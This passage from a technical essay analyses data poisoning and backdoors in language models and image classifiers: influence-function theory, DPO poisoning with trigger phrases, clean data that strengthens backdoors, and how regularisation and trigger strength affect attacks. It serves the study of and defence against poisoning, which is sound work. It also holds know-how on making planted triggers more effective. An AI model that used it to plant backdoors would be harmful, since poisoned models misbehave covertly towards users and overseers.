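The gradient (0, 3) has three times the dot product with the target that (1, 0) has, but about a thirtieth of the influence. Requiring all gradients to have the same length doesn't help, since (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) both have length 1 and ranking them by dot product still gives the opposite order to ranking them by influence. The last gradient has a positive dot product with the target but makes the harmful answer less likely.

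The designers expect poison gradients to avoid directions of high curvature, because clean preference data contain few emotionally intense prompts. This is plausible for whatever part of the gradient is specific to anger. But a poisoned pair also contains a violent request, a harmful answer and a more harmless one, and such material is common in the clean data, where the designers' classifier found 8,578 prompts with violent content. Clean pairs that favour refusals push much the same parameters the opposite way, which tends to make the curvature high in those directions.

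They also reduce the embeddings to a few main directions of variation before grouping the remarks, and argue that this helps to avoid steep directions of the loss. But the main directions among the embeddings of angry remarks have no established connection to the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are directions in parameter space, so one would have to measure the overlap.

### Why diversity has no first-order benefit

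The last step adds up the groups. The designers assume that a remark's influence on other groups is negligible, perhaps because positive and negative effects cancel. With 100 groups and one remark from each, there are 100 effects within groups and 9,900 between them. If the effects between groups averaged 2% of those within groups, their total would be about twice the total within groups.

The experiments suggest that the effects between groups are substantial. The designers tested several models on angry remarks about two topics that were absent from training. For Llama-3.2-1B with 1% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded on 54.3% of prompts on the new topics, compared with 56.0% for unseen remarks on familiar topics. With 10% poisoned, the rates were 79.3% and 75.8%. In two larger Llama models, the attack also worked about as well on the new topics as on the familiar ones. Remarks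 on the new topics may resemble the poisoned ones in style and so belong to the same groups, but the attack probably would not transfer this well without any influence between groups.

The published sum also has an error in its weights. It leaves out the division of the poison weight among the remarks, which the designers' earlier definition includes by averaging over the poisoned pairs. Suppose the target family consists of ten equally common groups, a remark has an influence of 1 on its own group and none on the others, and the total poison weight is fixed at 1. If the attacker uses one remark from each group, each remark gets a tenth of the weight and affects a tenth of the family, so the average influence is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If the attacker repeats a single remark, it gets all the weight and still affects a tenth of the family, so the average is again 0.1. The published sum would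 give 1 for the diverse set.

With the weights corrected, the formula gives no reason to prefer a diverse set. A set's influence on the target family is the average of its members' influences, which can't exceed the largest of them. Repeating the most influential remark is therefore always at least as good as mixing it with others. If the remarks are chosen at random, the expected influence is the same for one remark as for a hundred.

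This prediction can be checked against the table, which gives the attack success rate on unseen remarks. The designers trained models with one or many remarks, either random or central. The results for a single random remark are averages over several draws. "Many" means 100 different remarks when 1% of the pairs were poisoned and 2,000 when 10% were.

| Model and share poisoned | One random | Many random | One central | Many central |
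|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 40.0% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 10% | 46.7% | 63.0% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 1% | 43.0% | 57.1% | 51.3% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | 49.8% | 57.8% | 62.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, 1% | 50.0% | 60.1% | 59.8% | 65.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, 10% | 55.8% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 82.6% |

Many random remarks beat one random remark in every row, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The formula predicts the average loss, while the table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer, so this isn't a strict refutation. But diversity clearly helps in practice, and the reason must be something the first-order formula leaves out.

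### Repetition, diversity and what the ablations test

In further experiments on the smallest model, the designers varied the number of different remarks while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed. As the number of remarks grew, success on unseen remarks rose and then fell. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, the best result came from 100 remarks with four repetitions each. With 10% poisoned, a much larger set worked best. The designers suggest that a remark needs a minimum number of repetitions before it affects similar remarks, so a small amount of poison has little effect if an attacker divides it among too many remarks.

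A threshold can produce this pattern. Suppose again that there are ten groups and the model starts giving harmful answers to a group's remarks once that group has received a poison weight of 1. With a total weight of 10, covering all ten groups gives a success rate of 100%, while repeating one remark gives 10%. With a total weight of 1, covering all the groups gives 0%, and repeating one remark still gives 10%. Covering every group therefore helps only if there is enough poison for each to reach the threshold, and otherwise hurts. A first-order formula has no thresholds, so these results support the designers' informal explanation and not their proposition.

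They also varied how many main directions of the embeddings they kept. As they kept more, success first rose and then fell, which they attribute to irrelevant information in the extra directions. In another test, they used embeddings from OPT-1.3B to choose the remarks for an attack on Llama-3.2-1B. Success on unseen remarks was 51.1% with 1% poisoned and 69.5% with 10%, somewhat lower than with Llama's own embeddings but higher than with random remarks. General similarity between remarks therefore seems to matter, whether or not it reflects the gradients of the model under attack.

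These ablations all measured outcomes. Central remarks worked better than random ones, which is good evidence for the method but doesn't test the premises about smooth gradients, steep directions or effects between groups. Testing those would require computing φ(z) for a sample of pairs, estimating H⁻¹ with a method such as EK-FAC, and checking whether pairs with closer embeddings have more influence on each other.

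A backdoor also requires the model to behave normally on other prompts. The proposition doesn't establish this, because its A measures the model's preferences only on prompts with a trigger. A separate experiment tested it with violent and harmless prompts that should not have produced harmful answers. With 1% of the data poisoned, Llama-3.2-1B gave harmful answers to 20.2% of these prompts after training on many central remarks and 22.3% after training on many random ones.

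A lower DPO loss does not guarantee a successful attack either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that, in DPO experiments with 10% poisoned pairs, a Pythia model's preference for the planted answer rose from 6.5% to 98.7% of cases, and a Qwen model's rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. The answers the models wrote for new prompts only partly reflected this preference. DPO rewards a larger margin between the log-probabilities of the planted answer and the other answer, and this margin can grow while both answers become less likely. If the log-probability of the planted answer falls from −50 to −55 and that of the other answer falls from −40 to −70, the margin rises from −10 to +15, but the model becomes about 150 times less likely to write the planted answer.

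### What a theorem would need

One can repair the step from similar remarks to influence by including the curvature. Suppose that H is positive definite with smallest eigenvalue λ, and that the smoothness condition holds for a poisoned pair z and a target pair z′ whose embeddings are a distance d apart. Let q = φ(z′)ᵀH⁻¹φ(z′), which is the target's influence on itself, leaving out the sigmoid factors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

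φ(z′)ᵀH⁻¹φ(z) ≥ q − Ld√(q/λ).

The influence must be positive if d is less than √(qλ)/L. This is a valid version of the designers' intuition, but it is weak when the loss has flat directions. If q and L are both 1, the guarantee requires d to be below 0.1 when λ is 0.01, and below 0.01 when λ is 0.0001. In the example with the target (1, 1), the poison gradient (1, 0) is at a distance of 1. If L is 1 and the embeddings are also 1 apart, the inequality guarantees an influence of only 0.05, although the true value is 10. A proof that central remarks have more influence than random ones would also need an upper bound on the influence of the random remarks, and that bound would have to be below the lower bound for the central ones.

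The theorem must also cover a realistic amount of poison, and Yang and colleagues prove one that does for the log-linear model. If the gradient of the poisoned loss at some target parameters has length at most e, the trained parameters lie within e/λ of the target, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The poison doesn't have to be small, because the penalty makes the loss curve by at least λ everywhere. They also prove that to reach the target exactly, an attacker must swap at least ‖g‖/(2β) labels, where g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 20, that is at least 100 labels.

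Jian and Yang take a different approach, which doesn't require a convex loss or an inverse Hessian. They follow the training steps of an attack on models that process both images and text. Let M be the average margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to the attacker's, so that a negative M means that the attack has reversed the preference on average. They prove that after T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η,

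M_T ≤ M₀ − Tη(a − e), where e = (η/2)(L₁G(T − 1) + L₂G²).

Here a is the dot product of the gradient of M and the gradient of the training loss, both taken at the start. G is an upper limit on the length of the training gradient, L₁ limits how quickly the dot product can change as the parameters move, and L₂ does the same for the gradient of M. A plain dot product is the right quantity because the theorem counts individual steps and includes the effect of curvature in the error term e.

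That error grows with the length of training. Suppose M₀ = 1, a = 2, η = 0.01 and the three constants are all 1. After 100 steps, e is 0.5 and M is at most −0.5, so the preference must have reversed. After 400 steps, e is 2 and the theorem guarantees only that M is at most 1, its starting value. The attack may well have succeeded by then, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, and Jian and Yang leave the extension to AdamW for future work.

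## Why adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor

The theorems about poisoned preferences cover changes to the poison while the clean data stays fixed. Changing the clean data can matter just as much, and the effect can be the opposite of what one would expect. Clarke and colleagues use the term "homeopathic learning" for cases where clean data makes poison effective, as it did for the model that answered Michael in German. The name refers to the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. A regression with only two weights reproduces much of the effect, and it is small enough to check each step of an influence argument against the exact answer.

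### German answers from lists of numbers

In that experiment, the teacher that wrote the poisoned lists and the student that learned from them were both copies of the language model Qwen3-8B. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through unrelated data like these lists. Clarke and colleagues kept only lists of five to ten integers in the right format. The clean requests contained a name other than Michael or no name. After fine-tuning the student, the researchers asked it ten everyday questions with and without the name Michael.

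The rate of German answers for Michael rose as the researchers added clean lists, but more clean lists also meant more training steps. To rule out the extra steps as the cause, they trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, which included 100,000 clean lists. That student never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones had little effect either, with at most 4.0% of the answers in German.

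When the researchers removed the trigger names from nine versions of the experiment, the German answers disappeared in all of them, even where the rate had been above 90%. The backdoor did not require repeated training on the same data. A student that saw 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists only once answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time.

They also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was zero when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs with newly generated lists, the rate was 36.7% when 30% were poisoned, and it peaked when 35% were poisoned. The height and position of the peak are therefore uncertain, but teachers that answered in Spanish or French produced the same rise and fall.

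### Bird names, reward hacking and digits

Three further experiments involved no subliminal learning. The table shows how often each model showed the planted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poison only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names | Answers as if from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
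| Reward hacking | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digit classifier | Labels other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The bird names came from Audubon's *Birds of America*, published in 1838. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on outdated names from the book gave it a broad 19th-century persona. Clarke and colleagues used 600 such examples with the name Michael in the request, then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, answered with names from the book that are still in use. The persona appeared for Michael and rarely for anyone else. A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, reached 77.3% with 600 poisoned examples, but only 7.7% when trained for the same number of steps with 100.

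These persona rates are probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and when the researchers checked 220 of Gemma's answers that the grader had marked as 19th-century, only 55.5% had a coherent persona. Much of the rest contained archaic fragments, which also appeared only for Michael.

Reward hacking means meeting the literal criteria of an evaluation without serving its purpose. In one training example, the user asks for a definition and says the score depends on the share of technical terms, so the answer is just a string of technical terms. The trigger was an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for such behaviour during training to keep it from spreading. For the clean examples, the untrained model answered similar tasks under an ordinary assistant prompt.

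With 20% of the examples poisoned, the student gave misaligned answers to 15.7% of general questions under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary one. The untrained model's rate under the inoculation prompt was 4.3%. This effect is the smallest of the four, and the researchers reported each run at its most misaligned stage, which raises the rates a little. But every training set had 970 examples, so extra training steps can't explain the difference.

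The effect of clean data is clearest in the digit classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. They mixed these with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and tested whether the patch would make the classifier label a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. It rarely did until they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the patch's success rate to 6.2%. Because the number of training steps was fixed, the network trained on each poisoned image about 8 times with the clean images added, instead of 38.

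Without the clean images, the network also labelled 83.5% of the *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had learned to associate the label 7 with those digits as well as with the patch. Adding the clean images broke the association with the digits, and the association with the patch became strong enough to affect digits that had never been poisoned.

### Which clean data works

Clean data had the most effect when it closely resembled the poison but lacked the trigger and the trait. In the reward-hacking experiment, Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean examples with other datasets. The misalignment rate fell from 15.7% to 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding tasks, 7.6% with science and logic questions, and 6.0% with mathematical word problems, which is slightly below the rate for poison alone.

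For the number lists, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect completely. Replacing half of them lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% when the original model wrote the answers to the instructions, and to 10.4% when the answers came from the dataset. For the bird names, the best clean data used the same birds as the poison but gave their modern names instead of their archaic ones. With 200 poisoned examples among 5,000, this produced a persona rate of 60.1% in Qwen, compared with 39.8% when the clean data used other birds from Audubon's book.

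Clean answers can strengthen a backdoor even when they are poor answers. When the researchers filled the clean lists with random integers, Gemma still answered Michael in German at peak rates of 38% to 46%, compared with 88% to 98% for clean lists from the original model. But Qwen showed no consistent rise with random integers.

### A regression with two weights

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The student has to decide how much of the trait to attribute to the task and how much to the trigger. Let t be the task weight and g the trigger weight. A poisoned example contains both features and has a trait value of 1, so its error is t + g − 1. A clean example contains only the task and has a trait value of 0, so its error is t. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training minimises

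n_p(t + g − 1)² + (a + n_c)t² + cg².

The constants *a* and *c* come from the penalty and have the same effect as *a* examples that contain only the task and *c* examples that contain only the trigger, all without the trait. The researchers assume that the network represents the task much more strongly than a single name. A stronger feature needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same response, and a smaller coefficient incurs a smaller penalty, so *a* is much smaller than *c*.

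At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to t and g are both zero:

n_p(t + g − 1) + (a + n_c)t = 0,

n_p(t + g − 1) + cg = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives t = cg/(a + n_c). The second equation gives 1 − t − g = cg/n_p, which is the part of the trait that the student fails to fit. Since g, t and this remainder add up to 1,

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

An everyday question can contain the name Michael but not the number task, so only g affects the answer. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, t is 0.96 and g is 0.03. The student has learned the trait but attached it to number lists, so it doesn't show in conversation. With 100,000 clean examples, t falls to 0.01 and g rises to 0.76.

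Clean data has less effect the less it resembles the poison. The researchers represent this by multiplying n_c by a factor q, which is 1 for the same requests without the trigger and 0 for unrelated data.

They compare this to a standard model of animal learning by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. If a light and a tone always come together before food, a strong association between the light and food limits what the animal learns about the tone. Showing the light without food weakens that association, and the tone's association with food can then grow stronger. The clean lists correspond to the light without food.

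If this explanation is right, training on poison alone should move the network slightly towards German on every prompt, while training on the mixture should move it a long way, but only for Michael. To test this, the researchers measured how far training had shifted two students' activations in the direction that an instruction to answer in German produces. The instruction itself causes a shift of 736 units. Training on poison alone caused a shift of 100 units for Michael and 51 for other names, while training on the mixture caused a shift of 600 for Michael and almost none for other names.

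### Influence at the poisoned model

One can derive influence from Clarke and colleagues' model, though they don't calculate it. Let the behaviour measure A be g, and start from the model trained only on poison. The loss is a sum, so one unit of weight corresponds to one example.

A clean example has a loss of t², so its gradient is (2t, 0), with the task weight first. The gradient of A is (0, 1). The dot product of these gradients is zero, so a method that only compares gradients would assign clean examples zero influence on the backdoor.

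The inverse Hessian changes this result. The Hessian has 2(n_p + a) and 2(n_p + c) on its diagonal, and 2n_p in the other two places because every poisoned example involves both weights. The off-diagonal entries of its inverse are −n_p/(2D), where D = n_p·a + n_p·c + ac. The influence of a clean example on g is therefore

−(−n_p/(2D)) × 2t = n_p·t/D.

This is positive whenever there is any poison. With the illustrative constants it is 0.00061, so each of the first clean examples raises g by about that much.

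The poisoned examples create a valley in the loss landscape where t + g is close to 1. A clean example pushes t down and has no direct effect on g. But lowering t alone would raise the loss on the poisoned examples, so the parameters move along the valley floor, where g rises as t falls.

TracIn would miss this effect, because the dot product is zero at every checkpoint. EK-FAC would miss it too if the task and trigger weights were in different layers, since it ignores curvature between layers. Damping would make the estimated influence smaller but could not change its sign.

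One can repeat the calculation with any number of clean examples already in the data. The influence of one more is then

g²c/(a + n_c)²,

which is also always positive. The direct effect therefore has the same sign along the whole path, so within this model the sign of the prediction is correct for any amount of clean data. The size is a different matter. The linear prediction in the table extends the initial slope from zero clean examples.

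| Clean examples | Exact g | Linear prediction | Influence of one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.00061 |
| 50 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.00056 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.00018 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 61 | 0.00000009 |

The prediction is good for 50 clean examples, but for 100,000 it exceeds 1, which is impossible for g. With 5,000 poisoned examples, g levels off at 0.77.

The last row also shows that an auditor who trusted the influence scores of a finished model would wrongly conclude that the clean data did not contribute to the backdoor. Each clean example now has almost no influence, and the sum of all 100,000 scores predicts that removing the clean data would lower g by only 0.009. Removing it would actually lower g by 0.73 and almost eliminate the backdoor.

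### Influence at the clean model

The base point in the proposition about angry remarks was the clean model. In the two-weight model, a first-order argument from there captures none of the effect of clean data.

Without poison, both weights are zero. The gradient of a clean example is then zero, so clean data has no direct effect. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 2(a + n_c) and 2c, and the gradient of a poisoned example is (−2, −2). The poison's influence on g is therefore 2/(2c) = 1/c. This doesn't depend on n_c, so the first-order interaction between poison and clean data is zero.

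Expanding the exact formula for small amounts of poison gives

g ≈ n_p/c − n_p²[1/c² + 1/(c(a + n_c))].

The clean data appears only in the part with n_p². A single poisoned example raises the trigger weight by about 1/c, however much clean data there is. But it also raises the task weight, so the trigger weight accounts for less of the trait in the other poisoned examples. Clean data reduces this interference by keeping the task weight down.

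The interference is small when there is little poison. With five poisoned examples, adding 100,000 clean ones raises g only from 0.0030 to 0.0033. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the same clean data raises it from 0.032 to 0.76. We can use a first-order argument from the clean model to predict correctly that clean data hardly matters when there is very little poison, but not to predict its effect when there is a realistic amount.

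Clean data also increases the effect of adding more poison. In the model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples alone, one more poisoned example raises g by 0.00000006. When the data also includes 100,000 clean examples, it raises g about 570 times as much.

### When the number of poisoned examples matters

The same formula also covers cases where clean data makes little difference. Once a + n_c is much larger than c, the last term in the denominator is negligible and

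g ≈ 1/(1 + c/n_p).

The strength of the backdoor then depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found this pattern in much larger experiments. Their 250 poisoned documents worked for models of every size they tested, and still worked when they trained two of those sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

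These experiments don't contradict homeopathic learning, because none of them used poison without contrasting data. For every poisoned example, the fine-tuning data included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. In pretraining, the ordinary text included many documents without the trigger. If the two-weight model applies, all these runs were already on the flat part of the curve.

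In this model, a backdoor also needs a minimum amount of poison, since g stays small if n_p is much smaller than c. With 100,000 clean lists, Clarke and colleagues found that Qwen never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned lists, but sometimes did after training on 500. With 1,500, the average rate of German answers at the end of training was 70.0%.

### When dilution weakens an attack

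Without a trigger, the model predicts the opposite effect. The student can then attribute the trait only to the task, and training minimises n_p(t − 1)² + (a + n_c)t². The solution is

t = n_p/(n_p + n_c + a),

which is roughly the poisoned share of the data. Every clean example now directly contradicts the poisoned ones, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues studied an attack of this kind in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). They told a teacher model to love a target, such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to ordinary requests. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target, but models fine-tuned on the rest still tended to name the target as their favourite. The attack worked even when the teacher and the fine-tuned model came from different model families.

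In tests with Catholicism as the target, success depended on the percentage of poisoned data. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a post about the same research, reports that a half-and-half mixture of clean data and poisoned answers to open-ended requests had no effect. Both of the mixtures with 40% poison may therefore have had little effect, and their similar results would then be weak evidence that the percentage determines success. But clean data clearly weakened the attack, since 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests without clean data led the model to name Catholicism more than half the time.

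A reader commenting on the post explains the contrast with Souly and colleagues much as the two-weight model does. Clean data counteracts a broad change in behaviour because it contains examples of normal behaviour in the same situations, but it doesn't counteract a response to a rare trigger that never appears in the clean data.

An experiment by Clarke and colleagues with risky financial advice further supports this. After training on 1,500 examples of such advice without a trigger, between 19% and 25% of the student's answers to general questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions lowered this to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as for the original model. When they instead attached an arbitrary tag to 6,000 poisoned examples, the same clean data left misalignment at about 40% with the tag and at most 3.6% without it. The clean data confined the misalignment to prompts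 with the trigger, but it did not create the backdoor, since the poison was already effective alone.

They also cite two earlier results on dilution. Simon Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated subliminal learning by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found that a universal backdoor did not form when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. The second attack did have a trigger, but lowering the poisoned share of a given dataset also lowers the number of poisoned examples, so the result doesn't show whether the share or the number mattered.

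Removing data can have the reverse effect, because a planted behaviour may reappear once the examples that suppressed it are gone.

### What the two-weight model leaves unexplained

Without clean data, g cannot exceed a/(a + c), or 0.032 with the illustrative constants, however much poison there is. Yet Clarke and colleagues found that Gemma answered Michael in German after training on enough poisoned lists alone. The highest rate of German answers in each run averaged 26% with 50,000 lists, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000. The control names never triggered German, so the model had learned the trigger without the contrast that the explanation requires.

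The result also depended on when the name was added to the data. When the teacher wrote the lists without seeing the name and the researchers added it to the requests afterwards, 30,000 poisoned lists were enough for Qwen to answer Michael in German between 28% and 70% of the time. The regression can't represent this difference, because both kinds of list have the same two features.

In the regression, adding both poisoned and clean examples always raises g. But in an experiment with lists from a misaligned teacher, the student's misalignment rate for Michael was 70% after training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists, and 26% after training on 150,000 of each.

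Batch size also affects whether a model learns the backdoor. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, Qwen sometimes learned it when it processed 128 or 256 lists per step, but never with 64 or fewer. At this ratio, a batch of about 200 lists contains one poisoned list on average. With the batch size fixed at 128, increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 lowered the highest rates from between 10% and 24% to at most 2%, whereas the formula predicts a rise. But a threshold of about one poisoned example per batch can't be universal, because the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained learned its backdoor with only one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch. The regression includes neither batches nor the optimiser, which also affected the results.

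The model predicts that the effect rises and then falls, but it doesn't predict well how much poison makes the backdoor strongest. For a dataset of fixed size, the formula puts the highest g at a poisoned share of at least √q/(1 + √q), which is one half when the clean requests match the poisoned ones perfectly. The first German experiment peaked at 30%, which requires q to be below 0.2. In the bird-name experiment with Gemma, the highest rates came at shares of 8% and 15%, which requires q to be about 0.03 or less. But the clean requests in both experiments differed from the poisoned ones in little more than the name, so q should have been much closer to 1.

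## Regularisation, trigger strength and length of training

Whether a poisoning attack works depends on the clean data, and also on how strongly the developer regularises, how long the developer trains, and how strongly the attacker marks the poisoned examples. These choices change the curvature of the loss, or how long the parameters have to move across it, so we can use influence arguments to make definite predictions about their effects. For regression and other simple models, we can compare those predictions with exact theories.

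### Regularisation as extra curvature

The influence formula suggests that regularisation weakens backdoors. Like damping, a penalty on squared weights hardly affects movement in steep directions but limits it in flat ones. When a trigger almost never appears in clean data, it lies in a flat direction, so the penalty should suppress the backdoor more than it suppresses what the model learned from the clean data.

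Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, turned this idea into a measurement. They combined influence with incremental learning, which studies how a model changes as it gradually takes in new data. Training minimises

R(θ) + pP(θ) + λΩ(θ),

where R and P are the losses on the clean and poisoned data, and Ω is usually the sum of the squared weights. As p rises from 0 to 1, the clean model gradually turns into the poisoned one. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against p. Its slope at p = 0 is the influence of the poison at the clean model, added up over all pairs of a poisoned training image and a triggered test image. To compare different classifiers, the researchers convert the slope into

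−(2/π) arctan(slope),

which is 0 if the model is not learning the backdoor at all and close to 1 if it learns it very quickly.

The derivation assumes that the parameters stay at an exact minimum as p rises. This is reasonable for the convex classifiers in most of the experiments, which separated pairs of classes such as 7s and 1s or airplanes and frogs. The learning curves fell faster with weaker regularisation, a larger share of poison, and a larger or more visible trigger. With some settings, the classifiers were accurate on clean images but mostly ignored the trigger. The weights of linear classifiers also grew as they learned the backdoor, which explains why a penalty on large weights slows that learning.

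The paper recommends regularising as much as possible without losing too much accuracy, but it describes the safe settings inconsistently. It places them at strong regularisation for support vector machines with curved boundaries, as expected, but at weak regularisation for linear classifiers. This may be a slip, since the paper's learning curves for linear classifiers suggest that strong regularisation is safer.

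The slope was much less informative for neural networks. Cinà and colleagues considered the influence formula too unstable for these models, so they fine-tuned ResNets with a small poison weight and measured how far the loss fell. With a weight of 0.01, a ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) scored 0.9955 whether the poison made up 5% or 15% of its images, but the attack succeeded on 41.6% of triggered images at 5% poison and 88.0% at 15%. The networks began to learn the backdoor so quickly that every score was close to the maximum, and the initial slope could not show how well they would eventually learn it.

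### A penalty that helps the poison

In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) also penalised squared weights, but found that a stronger penalty can make an attack more successful. They studied ridge regression on random inputs, with labels of +1 and −1 unrelated to the inputs. The attacker takes a share f of the examples from those labelled −1, adds a trigger of strength α to each and changes the label to +1. The attack succeeds if the model's output on a new triggered input is above zero.

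When there are many more examples than parameters, the model's weight on the trigger is about

fα / (1 + λ + fα²).

The published formula is twice as large. This must be a mistake, because without a penalty that formula makes the output approach 2 for a very strong trigger, although every poisoned example is labelled 1. The factor of two doesn't change whether regularisation raises or lowers the result.

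A stronger penalty shrinks the trigger weight, but it also shrinks all the other weights, which are pure noise in this model. The attack's success depends only on the size of the trigger's effect relative to that noise. The noise weights shrink in proportion to 1/(1 + λ). The trigger weight shrinks less because the poisoned examples add a curvature of fα² along the trigger, and the penalty has less effect in directions with more curvature.

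The effect is small in this model. With 0.013 parameters per example (the ratio Granziol and Flynn use for the MNIST digits), 1% poison and a trigger strength of 5, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the average output on triggered inputs from 0.20 to 0.11 under the corrected formula. The spread of the outputs falls by slightly more in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.06, so the attack success rate rises from about 95.0% to 96.5%.

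A first-order argument from the clean model would not predict this rise in the attack success rate. When the share of poison is very small, the trigger weight and the noise both shrink as 1/(1 + λ), so the penalty cancels out of their ratio and appears to have no effect. The rise comes entirely from the curvature that the poison adds. The conclusion also depends on the behaviour measure, because the penalty raises the attack success rate but lowers the trigger weight and the average output.

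Granziol and Flynn found that success tends to rise with the penalty when the share of poison is around 1%, where the attack is neither trivial nor impossible, but they stress that it doesn't always do so. They found a similar pattern in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where stronger weight decay (the usual form of this penalty in neural networks) made the attack more successful at ordinary learning rates and with little poison.

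The learning rate mattered far more. With 0.1% poison, the attack succeeded 2.4% of the time at a learning rate of 0.01 and 77.2% at 0.03, while clean accuracy rose only from 84.9% to 88.9%. This may help explain the weight decay result, because such networks have normalisation layers that cancel out the scale of many weights. Shrinking those weights therefore mainly makes each training step relatively larger.

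### Penalising sensitivity to the input

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a different penalty, with strength κ. A backdoored model's output changes sharply when someone adds the trigger, so Granziol penalised the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the *input* instead of the weights.

The theory uses kernel ridge regression, which predicts an output from an input's similarity to the training examples and serves as a model of very wide neural networks. With m identical poisoned examples, the change in the output on a triggered input is

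k₀ y m / (nλ + km).

Here y is the poisoned label, n is the number of training examples, λ is the ordinary ridge penalty, k is the similarity of the poisoned input to itself, and k₀ is its similarity to the triggered test input. If y and both similarities are 1 and nλ is 100, ten poisoned examples change the output by 0.09 and a thousand change it by 0.91. Doubling λ lowers these figures to 0.05 and 0.83, so the penalty reduces the effect by a larger proportion when there are fewer poisoned examples. The two-weight model gives the same curve when there is plenty of clean data.

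The formula assumes that the poisoned examples are nearly identical and that the clean data have a negligible effect on the output near the trigger. It therefore leaves out the competition between the trigger and everything else in the model. In the earlier theory, that competition made regularisation backfire.

In a linear model, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the list of weights, so penalising it is the same as increasing the ridge penalty. In nonlinear models, the penalty makes the output vary more smoothly with the input. Granziol proves that a larger κ always leaves the model less able to fit its training data, which is the trade-off in the paper's title. But the proof assumes a penalty on the gradient of the output, while the experiments penalise the gradient of the loss, which is also small wherever the model fits its data well. The theorem is therefore only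 a rough guide to the experiments.

Those experiments trained 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR images with an L-shaped patch as the trigger. With 2% poison and 90 epochs of training, raising κ from 10,000 to 100,000 lowered the attack success rate from 82.1% to 6.6% and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. All of these runs used random crops and flips of the training images. This augmentation did little against the attack on its own but helped a lot when combined with the penalty.

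| Study | What it penalises | Effect of a stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cinà and colleagues | Large weights | Convex classifiers learn the backdoor more slowly |
| Granziol and Flynn | Large weights | Trigger weight falls, but attack success often rises |
| Granziol | Sensitivity to the input | Attack success falls, and so does accuracy |

These results conflict less than they seem to. In both theories, a ridge penalty reduces the trigger's effect on the output. Their predictions about the attack's success differ because only one theory includes the noise that the trigger has to overcome. The experiments with the input-gradient penalty don't contradict those with weight decay, because the two penalties restrict different things in a deep network.

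The two studies that penalised weights still differ, since Cinà and colleagues found that strong regularisation could also lower attack success. The difference may come from the data. A ridge penalty shrinks the weights on low-variance features the most. In random data, the trigger varies more than the noise, so the penalty shrinks the trigger's weight less. Real images also contain features that distinguish the classes, and these usually vary more than a small patch, so the penalty shrinks the trigger's weight more than theirs. None of the three papers tests this explanation.

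### Triggers that are too strong

The curvature that poison adds matters more when the attacker changes the trigger's strength. A sticker on a stop sign can't be very conspicuous, but an attacker can mark the training images as strongly as they like. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether a stronger training trigger always improves the attack when the trigger at test time stays the same.

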